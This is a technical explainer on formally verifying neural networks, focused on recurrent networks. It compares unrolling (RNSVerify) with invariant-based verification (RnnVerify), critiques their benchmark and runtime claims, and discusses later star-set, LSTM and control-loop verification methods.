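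Combining tools can also save time even when one of them can solve every query. If A and B start together on separate machines and both stop when either finds an answer, the average wait is (8 × 1 + 2 × 30)/10 = 6.8 seconds. That uses 13.6 seconds of machine time per query, less than half of what B needs alone. Running A for 2 seconds and switching to B if A hasn't answered takes only one machine and averages 7.2 seconds. Both plans solve all ten queries, and neither requires knowing in advance which queries are hard.

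Some verifiers already work this way internally. In 2021 Marabou split its processors between running Gurobi on the query and running its own search. Brix and colleagues suggest a separate VNN-COMP category for programs that choose among existing verifiers, but warn that such programs would have to offer enough beyond tools that already combine strategies.

The gain from adding other tools may be smaller for carefully tuned verifiers. In the 2026 regular track, α,β-CROWN failed to solve 209 of the 3,373 queries, so all the other tools together could have raised its total by at most 6.6%. Of those 209, 77 are vision-transformer queries, and only ACT's surprising set of 200 proofs covers them all. König's users had default settings, as do most people who download a verifier for a new network. They would probably gain more from an hour with a second tool than from another hour with the first.

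## How are recurrent networks verified by unrolling, and how was an alternative tested against it?

The methods described so far are for feed-forward networks, which compute each output from a single input. A recurrent network reads a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or the frames of an audio recording, one item at a time. Its memory units store the values of hidden units at one time step and feed them back in at the next. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, use a toy network with one hidden unit, whose value at step t is also the output:

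hₜ = ReLU(hₜ₋₁ + xₜ), with h₀ = 0

The inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 give the outputs 0.5, 2, 1 and 0. The third output is positive although the third input is negative, because the network has stored the 2 from the previous step. In a larger recurrent layer, each hidden unit can use the stored values of every unit in the layer.

A query about a recurrent network also needs a horizon T, the number of time steps over which the property must hold. Suppose every input to the toy network lies between −3 and 3, and the query is whether the output can reach 16 within five steps. The correct answer is unsat, because the output grows by at most 3 per step and so can't exceed 15.

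### Unrolling

The obvious way to verify a recurrent network is to get rid of the memory. Unrolling makes T copies of the network and feeds the hidden values of each copy into the next. For the toy network and T = 5, this gives

h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(h₁ + x₂), …, h₅ = ReLU(h₄ + x₅)

which is a feed-forward network with five inputs and five ReLU units. Training algorithms for recurrent networks commonly use the same trick, as *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) points out.

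Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, were the first to verify recurrent networks by unrolling them. They proved that the unrolled network gives the same output as the original on every input sequence of length T. A proof about the unrolled network therefore also holds for the recurrent one, and anyone can replay a counterexample on the recurrent network, but neither result covers steps after T.

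Their tool, RNSVerify, turns the unrolled network into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Those variables record whether each ReLU is active. RNSVerify passes the program to the solver Gurobi. The method is sound and complete up to the chosen horizon, but the tool handles only networks with a single recurrent layer.

In a strictly layered network, the input x₅ passes through four layers before the network uses it. Akintunde and colleagues compared two ways of carrying such inputs forward. One multiplies all the inputs by their weights at the start and carries the products. The other carries the raw inputs and multiplies each only when the network uses it. Their test network had 16 hidden units and received two numbers per step, so the first method carries 16 numbers for each unused input and the second carries two.

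The network's task was to keep a pendulum upright by pushing it left or right. The property was that after n steps the pendulum had not fallen more than a given angle to the left. Akintunde and colleagues tried four angles from π/70 to π/10:

| Steps | Variables, products carried | Variables, raw inputs carried | Seconds, products carried | Seconds, raw inputs carried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 273 | 273 | 0.01–0.07 | 0.004–0.01 |
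| 4 | 2,494 | 1,590 | 0.4–7.2 | 0.2–5.4 |
| 7 | 8,171 | 3,915 | 54–208 | 0.5–32 |
| 8 | 11,130 | 4,970 | 240–693 | 0.7 |

From one step to eight, the problem grew 41-fold with the first method and 18-fold with the second. Carrying the inputs explains part of this. The pendulum also reacts to every push, so RNSVerify has to compute the network's output at each step, each time adding a new unrolling one step longer than the last.

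The second method took 32 seconds at seven steps for the widest angle but only 0.7 seconds at eight, probably because by then the pendulum can fall past that angle, so Gurobi only has to find a counterexample. RNSVerify found real faults in the controller. For three steps and an angle of π/70 (about 0.045 radians), it returned a run in which the pendulum starts upright and at rest, and the network pushes it the same way each time until it is 0.046 radians from vertical. Akintunde and colleagues conclude that the tool scales well with the number of steps, but they tested at most eight.

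Jacoby and colleagues describe a network unrolled over T steps as T times the size of the original, but for some properties the growth is much smaller. One of their own networks has four memory units followed by five ordinary layers of 32 units, or 164 ReLU units in all. Twenty full copies would have 3,280 ReLU units. If the property concerns only the output at step 20, however, the ordinary layers are needed only once, after the last step, and the unrolled network has 20 × 4 + 160 = 240. The number of inputs still grows 20-fold, from 40 to 800, and in the worst case the 76 extra ReLU units multiply the number of sign combinations by 2⁷⁶.

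### One copy and an invariant

RnnVerify, the tool Jacoby and colleagues built, avoids the copies that unrolling creates. It uses invariants, an idea borrowed from the verification of programs with loops. An invariant is a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step.

For the toy network, let m be the value in memory at the beginning of step t. The proposed invariant is m ≤ 3(t − 1). The proof that the output stays below 16 then has three parts:

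1. At step 1 the memory is 0, and 3(1 − 1) is also 0, so the invariant holds.
2. Suppose it holds at step t. The input is at most 3, so the new hidden value is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t. This value is the memory at step t + 1, where the invariant allows exactly 3t.
3. The output at step t is therefore at most 3t, which is no more than 15 for any t up to 5.

The first part is trivial. RnnVerify passes the other two to Marabou, a verifier for feed-forward networks, as queries about a "snapshot network", Jacoby and colleagues' term for a single copy of the recurrent network with m and t as extra inputs. For the second part, Marabou searches for values with m ≤ 3(t − 1) and x between −3 and 3 that make the new hidden value larger than 3t. For the third, it searches for values within the same limits that make the output at least 16. Both queries are unsat. The snapshot network is the same size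 whether T is 5 or 500.

If Marabou returns unsat for the third query, then no snapshot covered by the query violates the property. Every step of every real run corresponds to one of these snapshots, so the property holds for every real run.

A sat answer doesn't prove that the network violates the property, because RnnVerify can't distinguish a real violation from one that only the invariant allows. For example, the looser bound m ≤ 4(t − 1) is also an invariant, since 4(t − 1) + 3 is less than 4t. It allows a memory of 16 at step 5, and with an input of 0 the output is then 16. Marabou would report this snapshot as a violation, but no real run reaches it, because the true memory at step 5 is at most 12. If the query asked about 15 instead of 16, the answer would also be sat, but the violation would be real, since five inputs of 3 produce 15.

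It can only tighten the invariant and try again, but tightening too far also fails. With m ≤ 2(t − 1), an input of 3 can raise the hidden value to 2t + 1, above the permitted 2t, so the bound is not an invariant. For a single memory unit, Jacoby and colleagues propose a binary search for the smallest slope that passes the second part.

Layers with several memory units are harder because the bounds depend on one another. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(m₁ + m₂ + x), where m₁ is its own memory, m₂ is another unit's, and x is at most 3. If m₁ ≤ 8(t − 1) and m₂ is always 0, the new value is at most 8t − 5, which is within the limit of 8t for m₁ at the next step. If the bound on m₂ then has to rise to 2(t − 1), the new value can reach 10t − 7, which is above 8t from step 4 onwards, so the bound on m₁ no longer holds.

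RnnVerify therefore uses an optimisation solver to choose all the slopes in a layer together. The problem includes every time step up to T, so this part of the method does grow with the horizon, although Jacoby and colleagues say it was never the bottleneck in their experiments. RnnVerify stops after a preset number of failed attempts, and the result is inconclusive.

### When no straight line is good enough

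Some true properties have no proof of this kind, however long the search. Change the toy network so that it forgets half of its memory at each step:

hₜ = ReLU(0.5 hₜ₋₁ + xₜ)

With inputs up to 3, the output can never reach 6. RnnVerify's upper bounds all have the form m ≤ α(t − 1), however. The memory at step 2 can be 3, so α must be at least 3, and the best provable limit on the output at step t is 0.5 × 3(t − 1) + 3:

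| Step | Largest possible output | Limit from the best linear invariant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 9 |
| 10 | 5.99 | 16.5 |
| 20 | just under 6 | 31.5 |

RnnVerify could prove that the output stays below 10 for five steps but not for six, although the output never reaches 10. The constant bound m ≤ 6 would prove this for any number of steps, since 0.5 × 6 + 3 = 6, but it doesn't fit the template. Jacoby and colleagues chose linear bounds because most feed-forward verifiers accept them, and they name richer invariants as the main priority for future work. Lin and Hong (2026) report in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* that errors that build up over time remain a problem for newer methods too.

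### The speaker-recognition suite

Jacoby and colleagues tested RnnVerify on six networks that identify which of 20 people is speaking. They trained the networks on VCTK, a collection of English voice recordings. Each network takes 40 numbers per time step and has one or two recurrent layers of two to eight memory units, then five ordinary layers of 32 units and one output per speaker. Each has about 220 neurons in total, which is small even for networks used in verification.

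They picked 25 random input points and used every horizon from 2 to 20, which gives

6 networks × 25 inputs × 19 horizons = 2,850 queries

Each query compares the two speakers with the highest scores after the network runs for T steps on the original inputs. The query is sat if some permitted change to those inputs raises the runner-up's score at the last step to at least the winner's.

Each input point stays constant over time, so the network receives the same 40 numbers at every step, though the perturbations may differ from step to step. These sequences imitate speech poorly, since real speech varies constantly. They were designed this way partly because RnnVerify uses one snapshot to represent all time steps, so in its basic form it needs the same range of inputs at every step. Jacoby and colleagues explain that it could also handle ranges that change linearly with t. An actual recording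 would not change linearly, and a single range wide enough to contain all its frames would probably be far wider than the perturbations being tested.

The perturbation radius is 0.01 in the ℓ∞ norm, which they say "was selected arbitrarily". They don't give the scale of the 40 input values, so it's hard to relate 0.01 to any audible noise. Because they tested only one radius, the results also can't show how close any network is to its critical radius.

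Targeting only the runner-up makes the property weaker than ordinary robustness. With 20 speakers there are 19 wrong answers, and a proof rules out only one. Suppose the winner scores 3.0, the runner-up 2.9 and a third speaker 2.8. If the permitted changes can close the runner-up's gap by only 0.05 but the third speaker's by 0.3, the query is unsat, yet the network can still misidentify the speaker. The runner-up is a sensible first choice when only one query per input is practical. But Jacoby and colleagues describe each proof as showing that the network is robust around the tested point, which would take all 19 queries.

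### What RnnVerify proved

RnnVerify proved 1,919 of the 2,850 queries (67%) and was inconclusive on the other 931. It finished every run, with a median time of 5.39 seconds, a mean of 48.67 and a maximum of 5,701, or about an hour and a half. Marabou's checks of proposed invariants took 85% of the total. The appendix lists proofs and average times for each network and horizon, which add up as follows:

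| Memory units in each recurrent layer | Proved at T = 2 (of 25) | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 20 | All horizons (of 475) | Mean seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 475 | 7.5 |
| 2 and 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 475 | 15.2 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 | 336 | 162.2 |
| 4 and 2 | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 | 329 | 59.6 |
| 4 and 4 | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 240 | 8.3 |
| 8 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 64 | 39.2 |

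All 931 inconclusive results come from the four larger networks, where RnnVerify proved 51% of the queries. It proved the smallest share, 13%, on the network with eight memory units in one layer, compared with 51% on the network that splits eight units between two layers. This may be because each unit's bound depends on all the others in its layer, so RnnVerify has to reconcile more bounds at once in a layer of eight.

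The overall figure of 67% depends on the mix of horizons as well as the mix of networks. RnnVerify proved 88% of the queries with horizons from 2 to 5, and 58% of those with horizons from 14 to 20. Jacoby and colleagues attribute the decline to linear bounds that keep rising while the true values level off, as in the network that loses half its memory.

That explains the drop at short horizons, but it fits the results from T = 14 to T = 20 less well, because the number of proofs for each network changes by at most one over that range. If the bounds kept loosening relative to the margins, more proofs should fail. Perhaps the relevant memory units stay at 0 for the inputs that can still be verified, in which case a bound with slope 0 is exact at every horizon, but the published results don't show whether this happens.

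Whatever the reason, the last seven horizons account for 1,050 queries and add very little information. The whole suite rests on 150 pairs of network and input, and neighbouring horizons repeat one another much as neighbouring radii do in the traffic-sign suite. A smaller evaluation in the same document, with five inputs and 540 queries, shows the dependence even more clearly. In 103 of its 108 combinations of network and horizon, RnnVerify proved either all five inputs or none. (The text of that evaluation gives 295 proofs, while its table adds up to 385.)

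The running times include inconclusive runs, so the median of 5.39 seconds is the typical time until RnnVerify stopped, with or without a proof. The network with two layers of four units has the second-lowest mean, 8.3 seconds, although RnnVerify failed on almost half of its queries. From T = 7 on, RnnVerify proved only eight or nine of the 25 inputs at each horizon and took between 3 and 9 seconds on average, so it must often have stopped quickly without a proof. The network with a single layer of four units accounted for 56% of the total computing time.

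### The 931 undecided queries

All 931 inconclusive queries ended in "unknown" answers, not timeouts. Jacoby and colleagues say they don't know whether the networks are vulnerable on these queries or whether better invariants would prove them safe.

They don't report attacking the networks to find out whether the property fails on any of the undecided queries. PGD also works on recurrent networks, since it can follow the slope of the score back through all T steps, and it would have taken little computation on networks of 220 neurons. Without an attack, their results show only that the property holds for between 67% and 100% of the queries, by the bound for undecided queries given earlier.

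The suite also has no independent ground truth, and Jacoby and colleagues ran no other verifier on it, so we can't tell from their paper how hard the queries are or whether 67% is a good result. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023) later ran another verifier on the same networks and inputs and proved many of the queries that RnnVerify had left undecided.

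### The race against RNSVerify

To compare RnnVerify with unrolling, Jacoby and colleagues trained a seventh, smaller network with a single hidden layer, because RNSVerify's implementation could not handle the six in the suite. They ran both tools on it with the same 25 inputs and plotted the average time at each horizon T. RNSVerify's times rose steeply as T increased, while RnnVerify's changed far less.

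Both tools answered unsat on every query in this comparison, so there are no timeouts or inconclusive results to account for, and the two curves are easy to read. But it also means that the queries where RnnVerify had difficulty come from different networks than the queries where it was timed against a competitor.

Some evidence also casts doubt on the unsat answers that the two tools agreed on. Tran and colleagues analysed the small network exactly and found that it was not robust for 12 of the 25 inputs at T = 20, though they counted a change to any wrong speaker as a failure, not only a change to the runner-up.

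Jacoby and colleagues also tried a single query with a much longer horizon, T = 180, at which the unrolled network has 180 × 40 = 7,200 inputs. RnnVerify solved it in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify had not finished after 24 hours.

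## What can a runtime comparison against unrolling show?

On one small network and at one radius, RnnVerify's running time grew much more slowly with the horizon than RNSVerify's. Both tools decided every query, so someone choosing between them for a similar network could rely on the running-time curves. Jacoby and colleagues also call their approach orders of magnitude better than the state of the art, but the experiment doesn't support that broader claim.

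### The speed-up depends on the time limit

In the single query at T = 180, RnnVerify took 2.5 seconds and RNSVerify was still running after 24 hours. The speed-up on that query is therefore at least

86,400 / 2.5 = 34,560

This number depends on how long Jacoby and colleagues let RNSVerify run. If they had stopped it after an hour, the same experiment would have given a speed-up of at least 1,440 times.

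It is also far from typical. Tran and colleagues later analysed the same small network with their own exact method. It averaged 24.8 seconds at T = 20, which they describe as about ten times faster than RNSVerify, so RNSVerify must have needed roughly 250 seconds. If RnnVerify took about 2.5 seconds at that horizon too, its speed-up there was about 100. The ratio grows with the horizon, so a speed-up means little without the horizon and the time limit.

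### Unrolling still needs a solver

Unrolling only turns a recurrent query into a feed-forward one. The running time depends on the program that then solves the feed-forward query, and the two tools used different ones:

| | Gurobi | Marabou | Bound propagation with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolled network | RNSVerify | Not tested | Not tested |
| One copy and an invariant | Not tested | RnnVerify | Not tested |

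The advantage could come from the invariants, Marabou, or both. Gurobi was also a weak choice of solver by 2020, as feed-forward tests by Katz and colleagues had suggested in 2017.

The two toy networks from the previous section show how much the solver can matter. Their inputs lie between −3 and 3, and the simplest bounding method propagates intervals through the unrolled copies. For hₜ = ReLU(hₜ₋₁ + xₜ), the upper limit rises by 3 per step and reaches 15 after five steps, which proves that the output stays below 16. For hₜ = ReLU(0.5 hₜ₋₁ + xₜ), the limits are 3, 4.5, 5.25, 5.625 and so on, never reaching 6. The method therefore proves that the output stays below 10 over 500 steps, using one multiplication and one addition per step, while RnnVerify's linear invariants can prove this for only five steps.

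Larger networks need linear bounds, because intervals drop the relations between memory units. To bound the units at step t, a method like CROWN works back through all t steps, so a horizon of T takes T(T + 1)/2 backward steps. That is 210 for T = 20 and 16,290 for T = 180, about 78 times as many for a horizon nine times as long. The unrolling itself doesn't take exponential time, though splitting can if the bounds are too loose.

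A method of this kind, *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019), appeared a year before RnnVerify. It encloses each nonlinear function between linear bounds and substitutes these back from the output through every time step to the inputs. It also handles LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a widely used recurrent design in which gates control what the memory keeps. The method returns a certified radius, a lower bound on the critical radius. A certified radius of 0.012 would settle one of Jacoby and colleagues' queries at 0.01, while 0.008 would leave it undecided.

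Jacoby and colleagues did not time POPQORN, which they cite as a technique for one kind of property, robustness to adversarial inputs. All 2,850 queries in their suite are about robustness, so POPQORN would have been a natural second baseline. However, Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, found it too slow for speech classification because it runs a computationally intensive optimisation for every operation in the network.

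### What happens when one method gives up

When RnnVerify and RNSVerify both return unsat, their runtimes both measure the time taken to reach that result. When RnnVerify returns "unknown", its runtime measures only how long it ran before stopping without an answer, whereas RNSVerify, a complete method, would run until it reached an answer or timed out.

On a sat query, RnnVerify can at best return "unknown", while unrolling can return a counterexample. A comparison in which every answer is unsat leaves out the queries on which unrolling has this advantage.

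Network size also matters. RnnVerify's perfect record on the small network did not hold on the larger ones, and the comparison gives no direct evidence of how RNSVerify would scale.

### The same 2,850 queries with another method

Tran and colleagues re-ran RnnVerify's whole suite in 2023 and compared RnnVerify with their own method, which uses star sets. A star set describes all the values a layer can take as a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed vectors, with linear constraints on the weights. The exact version of the method splits a set in two whenever a ReLU's input can be either positive or negative. The approximate version keeps a single set and encloses the graph of each such ReLU in a triangle. Its "fully relaxed" setting also uses quick estimates of the bounds instead of the optimisation that tightens them.

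These are the results at T = 20, with the number of inputs proved robust out of 25 and the mean time per query:

| Memory units in each recurrent layer | RnnVerify | Star sets, approximate | Star sets, fully relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 in 5.0 s | 23 in 0.08 s | 23 in 0.05 s |
| 2 and 2 | 25 in 8.3 s | 9 in 92 s | 6 in 0.28 s |
| 4 | 12 in 151 s | 25 in 0.13 s | 24 in 0.05 s |
| 4 and 2 | 15 in 14 s | 18 in 14 s | 15 in 0.33 s |
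| 4 and 4 | 8 in 2.6 s | 21 in 509 s | 12 in 0.43 s |
| 8 | 2 in 14 s | 17 in 11 s | 9 in 0.07 s |
| All six | 87 in 33 s | 113 in 104 s | 89 in 0.2 s |

The approximate star method's speed relative to RnnVerify varies between networks in this table. It is more than 1,000 times faster on the network with one layer of four units, but 195 times slower on the one with two layers of four. It proves 13 more inputs than RnnVerify in both cases. Tran and colleagues' abstract gives a speed-up of 100 to 5,000 times for the approximate method, a range that excludes the slower result.

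Over all horizons, RnnVerify proved 968 of the 1,900 queries on the four larger networks and the approximate star method proved 1,666. These totals come from the paper's full table. The paper's text gives 1,241 for RnnVerify, which understates the improvement, and Jacoby and colleagues' own table gives 969. The star method's task was also harder, because it had to rule out every wrong speaker, while RnnVerify had to rule out only the runner-up. This may explain some of the star method's failures on the network with two layers of two units.

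Part of any difference between published times comes from the computer. For the network with one layer of four units at T = 15, RnnVerify averaged 365 seconds in the original study and 177 in the re-run. A new tool timed on the newer machine and compared with the old published figures would have looked about twice as fast, relative to RnnVerify, as it really was.

Average runtimes can be misleading, as the results for the exact star method show. On the small network at T = 20, five of the 25 inputs took 99% of the total time, and the network isn't robust at any of the five. The 13 robust inputs took 0.09 seconds on average. For the slowest input, the number of star sets grew from 3 at T = 5 to 34, 377 and then 4,181 at T = 20, and all 4,181 contained counterexamples. Tran and colleagues' method computes all these sets, although one counterexample is enough to answer a robustness query. A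 plot of average time against the horizon would make exact verification look impractical at long horizons, even though nearly all the time went on listing counterexamples that a simple search could probably have found immediately.

Tran and colleagues describe their method as avoiding unrolling, and it never builds the large feed-forward network. But each set at step 20 has 20 × 40 = 800 variables for the inputs, as many as the unrolled network has inputs, and each memory unit can double the number of sets at every step. The exact method therefore has the same worst case as unrolling, though its speed on the robust inputs suggests that it often does much less work than the worst case requires.

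The re-run also raised doubts about RnnVerify's answers. Tran and colleagues report that RnnVerify still declared the small network robust at all 25 inputs when they increased the radius from 0.01 to 1. Checking only the runner-up might explain the disagreement at 0.01, but that explanation is less convincing at 1. A bug in the tool or in the way it reads the radius seems more likely, though nobody appears to have published a diagnosis. A good start would be to replay Tran and colleagues' counterexamples and check whether the runner-up ever wins. If some of the unsat answers are false, the time RnnVerify took to produce them is irrelevant.

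### Current verifiers on unrolled networks

Later work on LSTMs suggests what a stronger solver can do with an unrolled network. An LSTM multiplies the outputs of its gates, and no simple formula gives the best linear bounds on such a product. Ryou and colleagues' verifier, Prover, samples points on the product's curved surface, uses a linear program to fit a plane below them, then lowers the plane until it lies below the whole surface. In their worked example, a single LSTM cell with one input between −1.2 and 1.2, the best planes for each operation give a lower bound of −0.11 on the margin, which is too low to prove the property. Prover then computes several planes for each operation and uses gradient descent to find the mixture that raises the final bound most, which is enough to prove the property.

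*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) tests α,β-CROWN on the hardest network from Prover's main experiments, an LSTM that takes each MNIST image as seven frames of 112 pixels. Prover had already verified more than 90% of the queries on the other networks. On the LSTM, α,β-CROWN decided more queries than Prover even without branch-and-bound, and more again with it. To bound this network, the verifier has to follow seven uses of the same cell, which amounts to unrolling it. So a general verifier working on an unrolled network has outperformed a specialised recurrent one, though only over seven steps.

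Nobody seems to have published a run of α,β-CROWN or a similar verifier on unrolled versions of RnnVerify's networks. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN's bounding library handles recurrent networks, so software support can't be the obstacle. Size doesn't look prohibitive either. The network with one layer of four memory units, unrolled efficiently over 20 steps, has 240 ReLU units, fewer than an ACAS Xu network, and 800 inputs, about as many as an MNIST image has pixels. The repeated weights could still make these queries harder than their size suggests.

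Other extensions, such as *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023), leave the same gap. That paper applies star sets to LSTMs using NNV, the tool that Tran and colleagues also used. A full comparison would need to run all these methods on the same networks, but the published experiments mostly use different ones.

### Control loops

The choice between unrolling and induction also comes up when a network controls a physical system. The controller reads the system's state, issues a command, and then reads the new state. Each command affects the next state it reads, so even a feed-forward controller has a kind of memory.

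*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual comparison of tools for such loops, which included four tools and 12 benchmarks in 2026. In one benchmark, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's acceleration. It issues a command every 0.1 seconds for 5 seconds, so a full unrolling would contain 50 copies of the network, or 5,000 neurons. In another, a network with 500 hidden neurons steers a small vehicle every 0.2 seconds for 10 seconds, so a full unrolling would also contain 50 copies, or 25,000 hidden neurons.

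Tools for these loops usually compute a set that contains every possible state after a short interval, then use it as the starting set for the next interval, instead of solving one huge query. This keeps the work per step manageable, but errors can build up. Suppose the state x changes to x − 0.5u at each step and the controller outputs u = x, so the state halves every time. If a tool treats u and x as separate intervals, ignoring that they are equal, the range [−1, 1] becomes [−1.5, 1.5] after one step. After ten steps the computed range is about ±58, while the true one is about ±0.001. CROWN-Reach, a relative of α,β-CROWN, reduces this error by symbolically combining its linear bounds on the controller with its model of the physical system.

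Induction requires checking only one step. Let V(x) = x² in the same example. Each step reduces V to a quarter of its previous value, so a state that starts between −1 and 1 stays there forever. A function that decreases like this along every path is called a Lyapunov function. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) uses α,β-CROWN to check the decrease condition for neural controllers. At every state in a box, V must either decrease as required or be at least a threshold ρ, which puts the state outside the region the proof covers. The verifier splits the box where necessary, and a binary search finds the largest ρ for which it can complete the proof.

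This removes the horizon from the problem but makes the number of state variables matter more. Cutting each variable's range into ten parts gives 10,000 boxes for four variables and a trillion for twelve. Graphics processors help, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports that α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of boxes at once. The boxes that are hardest to verify tend to lie around the target state, where the decrease in V approaches zero.

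A failed check is ambiguous in the same way as a failed invariant in RnnVerify. The controller may be unsafe, or V may be a poor choice. Any runtime comparison with step-by-step analysis should also include the time spent finding V.

No published study seems to have timed the two approaches on the same neural control loop. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, come close to the subject but not to the comparison. They analyse two carts connected by springs, with one recurrent network of four memory units as the model of the carts and another of eight as the controller. Their sets need one yes-or-no variable for each unstable ReLU, and these accumulate over time:

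| Step | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable ReLUs so far | 3 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Sign combinations at most | 8 | 32 | 64 | 512 |

The method can limit the number of yes-or-no variables and enclose the remaining ReLUs in triangles. With a limit of two, at most four combinations remain at step 5, but the computed sets are larger than the exact ones. Zhang and Xu describe this as reachability without unrolling, but an exact encoding of the unrolled loop would also need a yes-or-no variable for every unstable ReLU at every step. They give no running times and test no other tool, so the experiment can't show whether their method is faster than unrolling.

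### A fairer experiment

A better comparison would run both Marabou and α,β-CROWN on both the unrolled queries and the invariant queries, which would fill in the missing cells of the earlier table. The invariant queries need a small adjustment for α,β-CROWN, because it takes a box of inputs and an invariant such as m ≤ 3(t − 1) ties the memory m to the time t. For any fixed t, the invariant is an ordinary limit on m, so one small query per time step would be enough.

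The comparison should also use competent implementations of both approaches. If the property concerns only the last output, the unrolled network should contain the ordinary layers only once. The invariants needn't be straight lines. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis* (Zhang, Shinn and colleagues) already uses polytopes, which can relate several memory units to one another.

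RnnVerify's suite spends its queries on 19 neighbouring horizons at a single radius. Five horizons (5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) and four radii would be more informative. For each network, input and horizon, PGD could first find the smallest radius r at which it succeeds, and the queries could then use 0.25r, 0.5r, 0.9r and 1.1r. The queries at 1.1r are certain to be sat, because the ball contains the counterexample PGD found. With the six existing networks and two larger ones, this gives

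8 networks × 25 inputs × 5 horizons × 4 radii = 4,000 queries

With a limit of 100 seconds, the four combinations of method and solver would take at most 18.5 machine-days. At least some of the inputs should be real recordings that change over time, since constant inputs favor a method that uses one snapshot for all steps. If both approaches start with the same attack, the comparison should report the attack's runtime separately, because otherwise the runtimes on sat queries will mostly reflect the attack.

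The results table should give the numbers of proofs, counterexamples and undecided queries for each network and horizon, along with the total time including failures. Times on the queries that both methods decide are also worth including if the table gives the number of those queries. If an average includes timeouts, the penalty used for them should be given too.

If unrolling slows down sharply with both the old solver and α,β-CROWN, while the invariant method stays fast and still proves the same properties, the advantage comes from the invariants. If the gap mostly disappears when α,β-CROWN solves the unrolled queries, RnnVerify's lead over RNSVerify came largely from RNSVerify's use of an old solver.
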